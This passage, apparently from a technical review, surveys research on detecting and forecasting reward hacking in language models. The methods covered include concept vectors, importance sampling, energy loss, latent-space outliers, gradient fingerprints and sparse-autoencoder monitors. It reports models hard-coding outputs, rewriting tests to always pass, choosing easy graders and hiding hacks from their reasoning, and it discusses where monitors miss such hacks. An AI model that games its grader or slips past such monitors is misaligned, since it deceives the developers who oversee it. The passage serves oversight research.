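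Grader recognition on its own is an even less reliable warning. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined checkpoints from the reinforcement learning that built o3's capabilities. Reasoning about grading and oversight became more common during training, on both alignment tests and hard engineering tasks. On the alignment tests, the rate of explicit remarks that the task looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. But the observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low across all training environments. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that o3 checkpoints also increasingly acted on beliefs about what the grader rewarded, even against the wishes of users or developers.

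Beigi and colleagues suggest that PRIME may also predict misalignment outside coding. Across checkpoints, the joint score had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the rate of misaligned answers to non-coding questions, and the score rose about 45 steps earlier than that rate. Both measures rise during training, so this is only weak evidence of a link.

### What the hidden states add

The concept vectors seem to capture more than the wording of one exploit. When the researchers built the vectors without one family of exploits and then tested them on that family, AUROC was still 0.81 to 0.86. With shuffled labels, it was close to chance.

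The vectors also affect behavior. Adding them increased hacking, and removing all three reduced it. Removing them barely changed coding accuracy, whereas removing a different direction, associated with coding success, cut accuracy from 0.61 to 0.44. It is therefore unlikely that hacking fell just because the model got worse at coding.

The evidence on timing is much weaker, because the vectors come from a checkpoint after onset. If the model first stored the information along a different direction, the later vectors would miss it and the estimated date would be too late. The date could also be too early if the hidden states as a whole drifted towards their arrangement at step 200, since the projections could then rise before the model had the specific ability. Training a new probe at every checkpoint would help distinguish these cases.

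The hidden states also changed only 4 to 7 steps before the model's answers to the direct questions did. The two measures use different scales and separate thresholds, so such a small gap is poor evidence that the internal change came first. The researchers also recorded these hidden states while asking the model about exploits. To use them, a developer would have to keep asking the questions during training, and could simply read the answers instead.

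Other work suggests that vectors built early could remain usable. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) built directions for "shortcut", "deception" and "evaluation awareness" from pairs of everyday sentences. Directions built before and after reinforcement learning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical direction. Ustaomeroglu and Qu prepared a detector on a model before reinforcement learning, and it still worked after the model had learned to hack. These results make it worth building Beigi and colleagues' vectors early and testing them on later checkpoints, though neither result shows that those vectors are equally stable.

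In Wu and Tang's experiments, the shortcut direction tracked the hack rate more closely than evaluation awareness did. This suggests that knowing about the grader may matter less than a tendency to take shortcuts, at least in their setting, where the model could rewrite the tests directly.

An early vector would not remove the other limitations. The joint score depends on the model giving full answers, so a model that withheld information would look safe. The fixed set also contains only exploits the researchers already knew about. The results on left-out families are encouraging, but those families exploit the same testing software, so an unfamiliar exploit in another kind of task could be harder to catch.

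### Estimating the chance of a hack before one appears

EleutherAI (2026) tried to estimate how often a model would hack while hacks were still too rare to count. With direct counting, it would take about a million answers to see a one-in-a-million hack once.

The method is importance sampling, in which researchers sample cases where the rare event is more likely and then correct the estimate for that bias. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had used it to estimate how often small models would output a particular token, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used gradients to find inputs that made the token likely. A hack is a whole program, often preceded by a long chain of thought, so EleutherAI looked for ways of starting the reasoning that make a hack likely.

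A second model, the donor, writes the openings. The model under study continues from each one and produces a program. For one coding problem, the estimate is

estimated hack rate = average of [E × p(y) / q(y)]

Here y is the opening, p(y) is the probability that the model under study would write it, and q(y) is the probability that the donor would. E is 1 if the finished program is a hack and 0 otherwise. Averaging over problems gives the estimate for a kind of exploit.

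Suppose the model starts one in a million of its own answers with a particular opening, and the donor starts one in ten of its answers with it. The opening's weight, p/q, is 1/100,000. If half the answers that start this way are hacks, then 5% of all attempts are hacks with this weight, and the estimate is 0.05 × 1/100,000, or 5 in 10 million. This is correct, because the model would write the opening once in a million answers and hack in half of those cases.

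But suppose the model can also hack after a harmless-looking opening, which begins 1% of its own answers and leads to a hack one time in ten. This route adds 0.1 percentage points to the true hack rate, 2,000 times as much as the first. If the donor writes that opening only once in 100,000 attempts, a researcher who samples 100 openings will almost certainly miss it. The method is correct on average over endless repetitions, but almost every individual estimate will be far too low.

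A good donor therefore has to produce openings that lead to hacks and also sound like the model under study. EleutherAI's technique for this is reasoning interpolation:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on coding problems followed immediately by hacked programs, with no reasoning in between.
2. Let this donor solve the problems with reasoning. In EleutherAI's case, about 34% of its answers were still successful hacks, and the reasoning usually showed an intention to exploit the grader.
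3. Take the first words of the reasoning that led to hacks and use them as openings for the original model.

Fine-tuning never trains the donor's reasoning directly, so that reasoning should stay close to the original model's style. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the donor led to hacks 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model also assigned the donor's openings a much higher probability, with an average log-probability of −15.8 compared with −28.8 for Sonnet's. That is a factor of about 440,000 if the logarithms are natural.

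### Poor estimates and good forecasts

EleutherAI tested the method on GPT-OSS-20B while fine-tuning it on examples of exploits, then measured how often it used other kinds. Each problem contained a hint about its own loophole. To find the true hack rate, the researchers sampled up to 64 answers per problem without any supplied opening:

| Training step | Estimated hack rate | Counted hack rate |
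|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

Up to step 15, the estimates were too low by about two to five orders of magnitude. Between steps 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold even though the counted rate rose. Later estimates exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability. The early estimates usually depended on one to ten successful hacks with very unequal weights. A tiny estimate is therefore not evidence that a training run is safe.

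The trend was more useful than the level. For each kind of exploit, EleutherAI fitted a line to the first few estimates and used its slope to predict whether the hack rate would pass 10% before training ended:

| Forecasting method | AUROC after two checkpoints | AUROC after three |
|---|---|---|
| Openings from a donor copy of the model | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Openings from a donor in another model family | 0.63 | 0.82 |
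| Openings written by Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Probability of example hacks, with no reasoning | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The third checkpoint came at about step 15, and the average hack rate passed 10% somewhere between steps 44 and 76. The forecast therefore came roughly 30 to 60 steps before the hack rate passed 10%.

The perfect score covers only 16 cases, six where the exploit emerged and ten where it did not. A random ranking of 16 independent cases would be perfect only once in 8,008 tries, so luck is not the main concern. EleutherAI itself objects that the task was too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from a control model trained on ordinary coding and mathematics data, so the test mostly measured whether the forecast could distinguish a model trained to exploit from one that was not. The exploit-trained model supplied the other two negatives, and a random ranking would place both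 below its six positives once in 28 tries, so that result is encouraging but weak evidence.

In a real reinforcement learning run, the same training would produce some exploits and not others, and developers would also face exploits that nobody had listed. EleutherAI's donor had learned from examples of the exploits it was used to forecast, so this method, like PRIME's fixed set of programs, depends on knowing what to look for.

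Simply counting hacks would also have given some warning. Across all exploits, the counted rate rose from 0.03% at step 1 to 0.45% at step 15, although each measurement took thousands of answers. But for four of the more complicated kinds of exploit, the researchers saw no hacks until step 25. Importance sampling would be most valuable in cases like these, if its forecasts hold up on a harder test.

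### Accidental hacks and deliberate ones

To find out why the early estimates were so low, EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind real hacks for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass":

| Training step | Hacks examined | Hacks with no exploit word | Median position of the first exploit word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 98.9% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74.0% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41.0% |

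Most of the earliest hacks came from ordinary reasoning, like the innocent opening in the example above, that happened to end in an exploitative program. The donor's openings discussed exploits, so they missed hacks that arose this way. EleutherAI says the early hacks looked accidental and the later ones looked deliberate.

A model might exploit a grader by accident. In one kind of problem, the grader skips every test if the program contains a certain phrase, and the problem text hints at this. A model might copy the phrase into a comment because it looks like part of the instructions. Weak tests can also pass an honest program with a bug. In one of Deng and colleagues' environments, honest but wrong programs were fairly common among answers that passed only the example tests, while clear hard-coding was much rarer. Hard-coding still came to dominate, possibly because a model can use it on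 any problem with visible tests, whereas a bug that the tests happen to miss helps on only one problem.

In PRIME, Beigi and colleagues found that exploit reasoning comes about 60 steps before sustained hacking, meaning a hack rate of at least 25%. EleutherAI's hacks that looked accidental came mostly from checkpoints with hack rates below 0.5%. By the time the rate reached 6.6%, five in six hacks contained an exploit word. Despite their apparent conflict, both results fit a sequence in which a model first hacks by accident, training rewards those hacks, the model learns why they work, and deliberate hacking then becomes common.

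Reinforcement learning probably requires something like this sequence because, under the reachability condition, a model must sometimes hack before the reward for hacking can teach it to reason about exploits. Beigi and colleagues' grid of checkpoints fits this sequence. Some models with low joint scores already hacked 15% to 30% of the time, but their hack rates grew much less over the next 20 steps than those of models with high scores. Perhaps models can start hacking without much understanding, but their hack rates rise faster when they understand more.

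Wu and Tang's two models followed a third pattern in all five random seeds. From the first steps, the models often rewrote the function that would test their programs, but they included real checks that their own programs failed. They then went back to trying to solve the problems. From about step 25, they rewrote the function again and replaced the checks with print statements that always passed. Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking. But writing tests that one's own program can fail is also normal programming practice, so some of those early rewrites may have been as innocent as EleutherAI's accidental hacks.

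Nobody has yet shown the whole sequence in a single training run. EleutherAI taught exploits by example and put hints in the problems, while Beigi and colleagues used reinforcement learning without hints. The absence of exploit words in a model's reasoning also doesn't prove that a hack was accidental. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) trained four models on the same three exploits that Beigi and colleagues used. The reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of the hacks by the two Qwen models and nearly all of those by Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) also found a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model that hacked without mentioning it.

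Concealment seems a less likely explanation for EleutherAI's result, because it would have to be most common at the start of training and then fade as hacking increased. Researchers could test whether the early hacks were accidental by showing an early checkpoint its own hacked programs and asking Beigi and colleagues' three questions. "Accidental" would be a fair description if the model could not explain why the programs passed. Otherwise, the model already understood the hacks, even though its reasoning didn't show it.

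## Final-layer, latent-space and gradient signs of reward hacking

PRIME measures whether a model can explain an exploit, such as a hole in a test harness. But many models train on a reward that involves no tests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

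1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

A 2-point lead gives an 88% chance. Training then adjusts the language model, often called the policy, to write answers that score highly.

A reward model can overvalue features that tend to accompany good answers. People often like detailed answers, so it may give long answers high scores even when they are no better. The policy then drifts towards padding, repetition or excessive caution. This can happen without the policy representing how the reward model works, because training reinforces any answer that scores well. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answered a harmless question by refusing to discuss self-harm and then offering tips on exercise and sleep.

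*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from much the same team, simulated the process with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This model supplied both the gold reward and the preference data for training smaller reward models. When a policy was trained against an ordinary small reward model, the small model's score kept rising while the gold score eventually fell.

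Nobody can compute a gold reward at every step when the judgments come from real people, so for dialogue, Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label an answer as a hack if it contained a lot of irrelevant material, refused a harmless request or kept repeating itself. GPT-4 agreed with human reviewers on 97.5% of 200 answers. The onset of hacking is still harder to date than for an exploit like AlwaysEqual, because there is no sharp line between a thorough answer and a padded one.

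### Energy loss at the final layer

Miao and colleagues compared the hidden states entering and leaving the policy's last layer. They define the "energy" of a hidden state as the sum of the absolute values of its numbers, and

energy loss = energy entering the layer − energy leaving it

If (3, −2, 1) goes in and (2, −1, 1) comes out, the energy loss is 6 − 4 = 2. The energy loss for an answer is the average over all its tokens.

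They trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RLHF method. Energy loss rose gradually in every model and task, largely because the state leaving the layer shrank. Among the trained models' answers, hacked ones had higher energy loss than normal ones. The pattern was most consistent in the last layer and varied more between models in earlier layers.

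GPT-4 could not reliably label hacked summaries, so the researchers labelled them with InfoRM, their own earlier detector. InfoRM agreed with human reviewers on 95% of 200 cases, but the results for summaries still mostly show that two internal measures agree.

Energy loss also rises while answers are still improving, so a rise alone does not signal reward hacking. The researchers call the rise in energy loss seen in hacked answers "excessive" but give no numerical threshold, lead times or false-alarm rates. Their evidence shows energy loss rising at the same time as hacking rather than before it.

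They suggest that an excessive rise in energy loss makes answers depend less on their prompts, which can lead to reward hacking. Their theorem concerns the mutual information between prompt X and answer Y, the same kind of quantity that falls in template collapse:

I(X;Y) ≤ E[(energy loss + α)²] / (2σ²) + ln √(2πσ²)

E is an average over prompts, σ is a positive constant, and α is the average energy leaving the layer minus the average energy entering it. The researchers conclude that raising energy loss lowers the limit on how much an answer can depend on its prompt, as long as energy loss is below −α. Above −α, raising it increases the limit, and they leave that case unresolved.

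The theorem does not support their explanation. By definition, −α is the average energy loss, so the expected square is the variance of energy loss across prompts. If energy loss rose by the same amount for every prompt, the limit would not change. The proof also has a gap, because one step treats a probability density as at most 1 at a point where it is infinite.

Their direct measurement is better evidence. They calculated

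dependency = (perplexity without the prompt − perplexity with it) / perplexity without it

If the prompt cuts an answer's perplexity from 20 to 5, the answer's dependency on the prompt is 0.75. For a stock lecture on safety, perplexity might fall only from 10 to 8, a dependency of 0.2. In all three models plotted, answers with very high energy loss tended to have low dependency. This is a correlation, but it fits the examples of padding and needless refusal.

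### Penalizing energy loss

Miao and colleagues also built a training method, EPPO, which changes the reward to

reward − η × |original model's energy loss − trained model's energy loss|

On Llama 3, the best η was 35 for dialogue and 25 for summaries. At η = 35, a change of 0.02 in energy loss in either direction lowers an answer's score by 0.7 points.

GPT-4 compared Llama 3 8B's answers on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions:

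| EPPO compared with | EPPO better | Tie | EPPO worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with no penalty | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| PPO with a length penalty | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| PPO with a Kullback–Leibler penalty | 51% | 29% | 20% |
| PPO with InfoRM as the reward model | 39% | 36% | 25% |

Human reviewers also preferred EPPO to the length and Kullback–Leibler penalties, by similar margins. The advantage was smaller in other comparisons, such as Mistral on prompts about harmful topics, where EPPO beat the Kullback–Leibler penalty 36% of the time and lost 34%.

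Without a penalty, PPO's answers got much worse late in training. The length penalty reduced the decline but didn't stop it, because hacks such as needless refusals can be short. GPT-4 labelled almost none of EPPO's answers as hacks.

These results make EPPO a promising remedy, but they don't show that energy loss causes hacking, because any penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point may reduce hacking. Testing an equally strong penalty on a middle layer would help show whether the effect is specific to energy loss in the last layer. Penalizing energy loss also makes it less useful as a monitor, because it would stay low even if the model found another way to hack.

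Energy loss takes very little extra computation. A developer needs access to the policy's hidden states at one layer, which the network computes anyway, and a set of values from the original model on the same prompts. The measure requires no labels or special reward model.

### Outliers in a reward model's latent space

InfoRM, the 2024 method, changes the reward model. It places a short latent vector between the answer and its score, and training limits how much information that vector can carry. This is called an information bottleneck. If X is the pair of answers, S the latent representation and Y the human preference, the aim is to maximise

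I(S;Y) − β I(X;S|Y)

The first term favours information that predicts the preference. The second, weighted by β, penalizes whatever else the vector retains about the answers.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, so Miao and colleagues used an approximation. For each number in the latent vector, the network produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, then draws the number at random from that bell curve. The penalty for each number, before weighting by β, is

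½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every answer incurs no penalty, but it carries no information about the answer. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is 2.3 nats. Multiplying by a β of 0.1, a value used in later experiments, reduces this to 0.23, so the number would have to improve the log-probability of the correct preference by at least that much to be worth keeping.

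The bottleneck should remove details that don't help predict preferences. Answer length often helps predict them, so the bottleneck may keep information about it. Even so, policies trained with InfoRM wrote considerably shorter answers than policies trained with an ordinary reward model.

The researchers also noticed that hacked answers lay far from the original model's answers in InfoRM's latent space. They measured this with the cluster separation index:

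1. Group the trained model's answers into clusters in the latent space.
2. Find each cluster's centre and its distance to the nearest answer from the original model.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster, and add up the results.

If 90 answers form a cluster at a distance of 0.1 and 10 form another at a distance of 5, the index is 9 + 50 = 59. In a run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high.

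The index measures how far out the answers lie, so it had to jump when outliers appeared. To give early warning, it would have to jump before the answers got worse. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their monitoring lags somewhat and requires running the model on test data.

### The newer outlier measure

In October 2025, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with one based on Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely the original model's answers spread in each direction:

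D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here s is an answer's latent vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the original model's latent vectors. Suppose the latent vectors have two uncorrelated components with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An answer 10 units from the mean in only the first component has a Mahalanobis distance of D = 1, which is ordinary, while an answer 10 units from the mean in only the second has D = 10, which is extreme. The straight-line distance is 10 in both cases. In one test with Llama 2, only Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked answers from sound ones.

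The researchers then flag an answer if fewer than 1% of the original model's answers should be as far out, assuming a bell-shaped distribution. With two latent numbers, the cutoff would be a D of about 3. They call the share of flagged answers the Mahalanobis outlier probability.

An unchanged model should therefore score about 1%. But the researchers first discard the original model's most distant answers so that the rest fit a bell curve better, and this could raise the actual false-alarm rate. Developers would need to check that rate on fresh answers from the original model.

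Hacked answers were consistently outliers across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and fifteen datasets. In runs with an ordinary reward model, the outlier share stayed low at first, then rose sharply, so it is easier to use as an alarm than energy loss, which climbs throughout. But the researchers compare the rise with the appearance of outliers and do not report how many steps it came before answers got worse. Like energy loss, the measure has so far been shown to move alongside hacking, not before it.

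Subtracting a multiple of D from the reward gave only a slight gain over InfoRM alone for Llama 3 on AlpacaFarm, with 25.7% of comparisons won and 21.8% lost. The gain was larger on prompts about harmful topics, where InfoRM alone still left some hacking, with 43.6% won and 17.9% lost.

Miao and colleagues found that outliers did not reliably indicate reward hacking in an ordinary reward model, whose latent vectors were more scattered than InfoRM's. They conclude that their outlier measure and penalty apply only to InfoRM's latent space.

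A developer therefore can't add this monitor to an existing reward model and would have to train a new one, with a bottleneck, on suitable preference data. The developer can still train the policy on any reward, as in the runs where outliers were most common. These experiments cover dialogue and summaries, so it is unclear whether an AlwaysEqual program would be an outlier in such a latent space.

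The monitor uses only the policy's answers, so it doesn't need access to the policy's hidden states or weights. This makes it easier to use on a closed model, but it can't detect a hack that leaves no trace in the text. The developer has to run InfoRM on a sample of answers at each checkpoint. If InfoRM already supplies the reward, it computes the answers' latent vectors anyway.

### Gradient fingerprints

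GRIFT, the detector from Wang and colleagues, looks for hacks that the text may conceal. It sorts compressed gradients, called fingerprints, into two clusters and labels one of them as hacks. Wang and colleagues disguised answers as problem numbers in a setup where the reward came from checking answers, not from a model of human preference.

The researchers put adapters on the five layers whose hidden states have the lowest average cosine similarity to those of the layer before, which are the layers where the states change most. For each answer, they compute the gradient of −Σ ln p(token) with respect to the adapter weights, where p is the probability of each token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. They multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix, which reduces it to 1,024 numbers and roughly preserves the distances between the answers' gradients. They then scale the result to length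 1, so only its direction matters.

GPT-5.3 judges only the answers nearest each cluster's centre. The cluster with more answers that it rates as sound is treated as sound, and the other is treated as hacks.

An answer's hack score is then

e^(−d_hack) / (e^(−d_hack) + e^(−d_sound))

where each d is the squared distance to a cluster's centre. Distances of 0.4 to the hack centre and 0.9 to the sound centre give 0.62.

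This rule always treats one cluster as hacks, even if every answer is sound. A developer monitoring a healthy run would need to add a way for the judge to label both clusters as sound. Wang and colleagues tested the method on checkpoints where hacking was already present, so their results don't give a false-alarm rate for healthy runs.

They compared GRIFT with the TRACE score and with a language model that reads the chain of thought. Their accuracy measure, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are correct catches) and recall (the share of cases caught):

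F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On coding problems and multiple-choice logic questions, GRIFT scored about 0.80 and TRACE about 0.60. The text monitor scored about 0.10 on code and 0.40 on logic. On mathematics, GRIFT scored 0.77 at step 5, while TRACE and the text monitor reached at most 0.53 and 0.43 in the early steps. The comparison somewhat favours GRIFT, because GPT-5.3 labelled its clusters while the text monitors were older Qwen2.5 models, and a stronger monitor might have done better.

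F1 also depends on how common each kind of answer is. In one mathematics comparison at step 5, 109 answers were hacks and 261 were sound. Calling every answer a hack would give an F1 of 0.46 for finding hacks, but calling every answer sound would give 0.83 for finding sound answers. The researchers don't specify which class their F1 of 0.77 refers to, so it is hard to tell how good it is.

The contents of the clusters are more informative. These figures come from the researchers' test of replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one:

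| Task and training step | Truly sound, in the "sound" cluster | Truly sound, in the "hack" cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, step 5 | 80% | 36% |
| Mathematics, step 10 | 82% | 34% |
| Mathematics, step 20 | 47% | 4.5% |
| Code, step 75 | 59% | 10% |
| Code, step 375 | 57% | 9% |

The fingerprints clearly carry information about hacking, but on code more than 40% of the answers in the "sound" cluster were hacks. The judge had rated every example it inspected from that cluster as sound at both steps, so its ratings of 16 answers are a poor guide to the whole cluster.

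Gradients also seem to provide information beyond the text and hidden states. At step 5 on mathematics, clustering text embeddings gave an F1 of 0.58, and clustering hidden states from the same layers gave 0.65. Hacked and sound answers had similar lengths. By step 20, however, when 92% of answers were hacks, GRIFT's F1 had fallen to 0.16. The researchers attribute this to the clustering method, which favours groups of similar size.

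GRIFT therefore works best while hacking is spreading and gives no warning before the first hacks. By the counts above, 29% of the mathematics answers were already hacks at step 5, above the 25% that Beigi and colleagues use to define onset.

### Filtering training data with fingerprints

Wang and colleagues also used GRIFT to repair models that had started to hack. They stopped training early, sampled new answers to the training problems and kept those with correct final answers. They then removed suspected hacks and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table gives accuracy on the real task:

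| Training | Mathematics | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Stopped early | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Stopped early, then random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Stopped early, then TRACE filtering | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Stopped early, then GRIFT filtering | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| No loophole from the start | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |

On mathematics, most of the recovery came from stopping early. GRIFT beat TRACE by about 9 of 440 test problems on mathematics and 7 of 230 on logic, so either lead could be chance. Its advantage is clearer on code, where fine-tuning on randomly selected or TRACE-filtered answers left the model worse than stopping early did.

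GRIFT needs access to the model's weights and far more computation than energy loss. It reportedly takes 2.8 minutes per answer, compared with 10.2 minutes with adapters in every layer and 120 minutes with full gradients. At 2.8 minutes each, checking the 730 logic answers one at a time would take about 34 hours per checkpoint. GRIFT also needs the full answer, whereas sparse-autoencoder monitors can score an answer while the model is still writing it.

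## Detecting a reward hack while the answer is being written

Unlike GRIFT, monitors that read the hidden state of each new token can produce a score while the model is still writing. A developer could then stop a bad answer partway through or block an agent's action before it takes effect.

These monitors learn from labelled examples, and much depends on what the labels mark.

### From one token to a verdict

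Wilhelm and colleagues fine-tuned Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on mixtures of School of Reward Hacks and ordinary instructions. For every token one of these models writes, their monitor does the following at each of the last four layers:

1. It takes the token's hidden state, which in Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the hidden state as 8,000 features, most of them zero.
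3. The monitor rescales the features so that those with large values don't dominate. It then applies principal component analysis, which replaces them with a smaller set of combinations that capture most of their variation.
4. A logistic regression, which is a linear probe that outputs a probability, turns the weighted sum x of these combinations into a probability of hacking, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). If x is 0.85, the probability is 0.70.

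The monitor averages these probabilities over all the tokens and then over the four layers. It flags the answer if the result is at least 0.5.

Averaging the token scores works well when signs of hacking appear throughout the answer, but it can hide a short hack. Suppose 20 tokens of a 200-token answer score 0.95 and the other 180 score 0.1. The average is 0.185, so the monitor would not flag the answer.

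Wilhelm and colleagues trained the monitor only on the two extreme adapters for each model, one fine-tuned without hacks and one fine-tuned on nothing else. They then tested it on four mixtures it had not seen, using GPT-4o's judgements of the answers as the truth. These are the F1 scores:

| Hacks in the training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
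| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The monitor's labels clearly match GPT-4o's much of the time, but it is hard to tell how good these scores are. If 90% of an adapter's answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would get an F1 of 0.95. The monitor also scored 1.00 on all three adapters trained without hacks, but an F1 for catching hacks is undefined when there are none, so it is unclear which class the scores describe.

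The scores also come from complete answers that the models wrote without reasoning first. The monitor averages over the whole answer, so it produces a verdict only at the end. When a model does reason first, the monitor averages over the reasoning alone, so the verdict is ready before the final answer begins. Wilhelm and colleagues did not measure how accurate a verdict would be partway through.

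### Time courses within an answer

To see when the token scores were highest, the researchers asked the models to reason for about 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens and averaged the scores in blocks of 64. Llama's score was high early on and then gradually fell, while Qwen's climbed towards the end. Falcon's score rose late after training on data with 5% or 10% hacks and stayed fairly level after training on more. Each model's pattern was similar at all reasoning lengths.

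A rule tuned on one model may therefore fail on another. Checking only the start of the reasoning might be enough for Llama but would miss much of the signal in Qwen.

The early scores in Llama may not be early warnings, because the researchers did not mark where each hack began in the text. The curves are averages over many prompts and could partly reflect how each model tends to begin and end its reasoning.

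Llama and Falcon adapters trained on data with 5% or 10% hacks also scored higher when they reasoned first than when they answered directly. Adapters trained without hacks did not. Wilhelm and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning can amplify an existing tendency to hack, but they stress that their evidence is only correlational. The comparison is also between scores on reasoning and scores on answers, which are different kinds of text.

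### What the score means for an agent

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, applied the same monitor to agents that repeatedly reason, act and see the result. Their main environment was ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks, which they modified to add ways to cheat. For example, an agent could choose an easy grader or claim that it had finished the task.

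They tried to predict whether an agent's following action would be risky from its reasoning at the current step. Each token of that reasoning has a hack score and an entropy. The researchers summarised each of these two series with five numbers:

- the mean over the whole step;
- the value at the last token;
- the mean over the last 20% of tokens;
- the change from the early mean to that late mean;
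- the slope of a line fitted to the last 20%.

If the hack score averages 0.2 early in a step and 0.8 at the end, the change is +0.6, whereas a score that stays at 0.5 has a change of zero. The summaries can therefore distinguish a rising score from a steady one even when their means are similar.

The researchers also recorded the agent's context, including its previous action, how far it was into the task, how much reasoning it was allowed and, where available, whether the environment offered a way to cheat. Context should matter because a high hack score might lead to cheating in some situations but not in others, such as when there is no easy grader to exploit.

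A logistic regression combined the information. These are its results for Qwen, with all the adapters pooled:

| Following action | Information used | AUROC | Share caught by flagging the riskiest 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad action | Hack score | 0.57 | 20% |
| Any bad action | Entropy | 0.60 | 26% |
| Any bad action | Hack score, entropy and context | 0.67 | 31% |
| Exploit | Hack score | 0.77 | 68% |
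| Exploit | Hack score and entropy | 0.74 | 61% |
| Exploit | Hack score, entropy and context | 0.76 | 60% |

For bad actions in general, flagging the 20% of steps with the highest hack scores caught about 20% of them, little better than flagging steps at random. Adding entropy and context helped, but the best result was still modest. Bad actions made up 53% of the total, so even a perfect ranking would have caught only 38% of them by flagging 20% of steps.

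But a "bad action" could simply be an invalid move or a step backwards in the task. For actual exploits, neither combination in the table beat the hack score alone on either measure. Wilhelm and Kao put more weight on average precision, where adding entropy raised the result from 0.134 to 0.156 and using everything gave 0.137. Their evidence that the hack score needs context is therefore strong for bad actions in general but weak for reward hacking itself.

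Exploits occurred at only 184 of 7,322 steps. To catch 68% of them with the hack score, a developer would have to flag about 1,460 steps, of which only about 125 would precede an exploit. The hack score also did not consistently rise before risky actions. The direction and size of the difference varied between adapters.

### Whether the monitor detects hacking or the training data

The monitor learned to treat every token from the hack-trained adapter as hacking, even the harmless ones, so it may only be recognising traces of School of Reward Hacks. The agent experiments provide a useful test, because they show how often each Qwen adapter actually cheated:

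| Hacks in Qwen's training data | Mean hack score | Steps on which the agent chose the easy grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.28 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 0.89 | 22.5% |
| 100% | 0.97 | 1.0% |

(Wilhelm and Kao give an overall exploit rate of 45% for the 50% adapter, but this seems to count each exploit twice. The figures in the table add up to the 184 exploits in their prediction test.)

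The adapter trained only on hacks had the highest score but rarely cheated, while the 10% adapter had the lowest score and cheated more often. The mismatch between score and behavior was larger for Falcon. Its hack-only adapter averaged 0.999 and took no exploit actions, while the adapter trained without hacks averaged 0.075 and took some.

Wilhelm and Kao interpret the score as a sign of an underlying tendency that the model acts on only under certain conditions. That is possible, but the same numbers would appear if the monitor mostly recognised the training data.

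The hack score's AUROC of 0.77 could come entirely from differences between adapters. About three-quarters of the exploits came from the 50% adapter, and a detector that identified only which adapter was running, and ranked steps by that adapter's exploit rate, would have an AUROC of about 0.90. The best evidence that the score also distinguishes steps within an adapter comes from the 50% adapter, where the hack score alone reached 0.83 at one reasoning length. However, that test had only 39 exploits, and the researchers selected it as the best of several combinations of reasoning length and information.

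Wilhelm and colleagues' labels identify the model variant, as Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *HACKTRACE*. They took a cleaner approach, comparing honest and dishonest answers from a single model, Qwen3-8B. They told the model to make a test file report success "by any means necessary". GPT-5.4 then labelled each result by whether it contained a shortcut, such as a deleted test or a hard-coded output. They calculated AUROC separately for each programming problem, so a monitor could not score well just by recognising problems that invite cheating.

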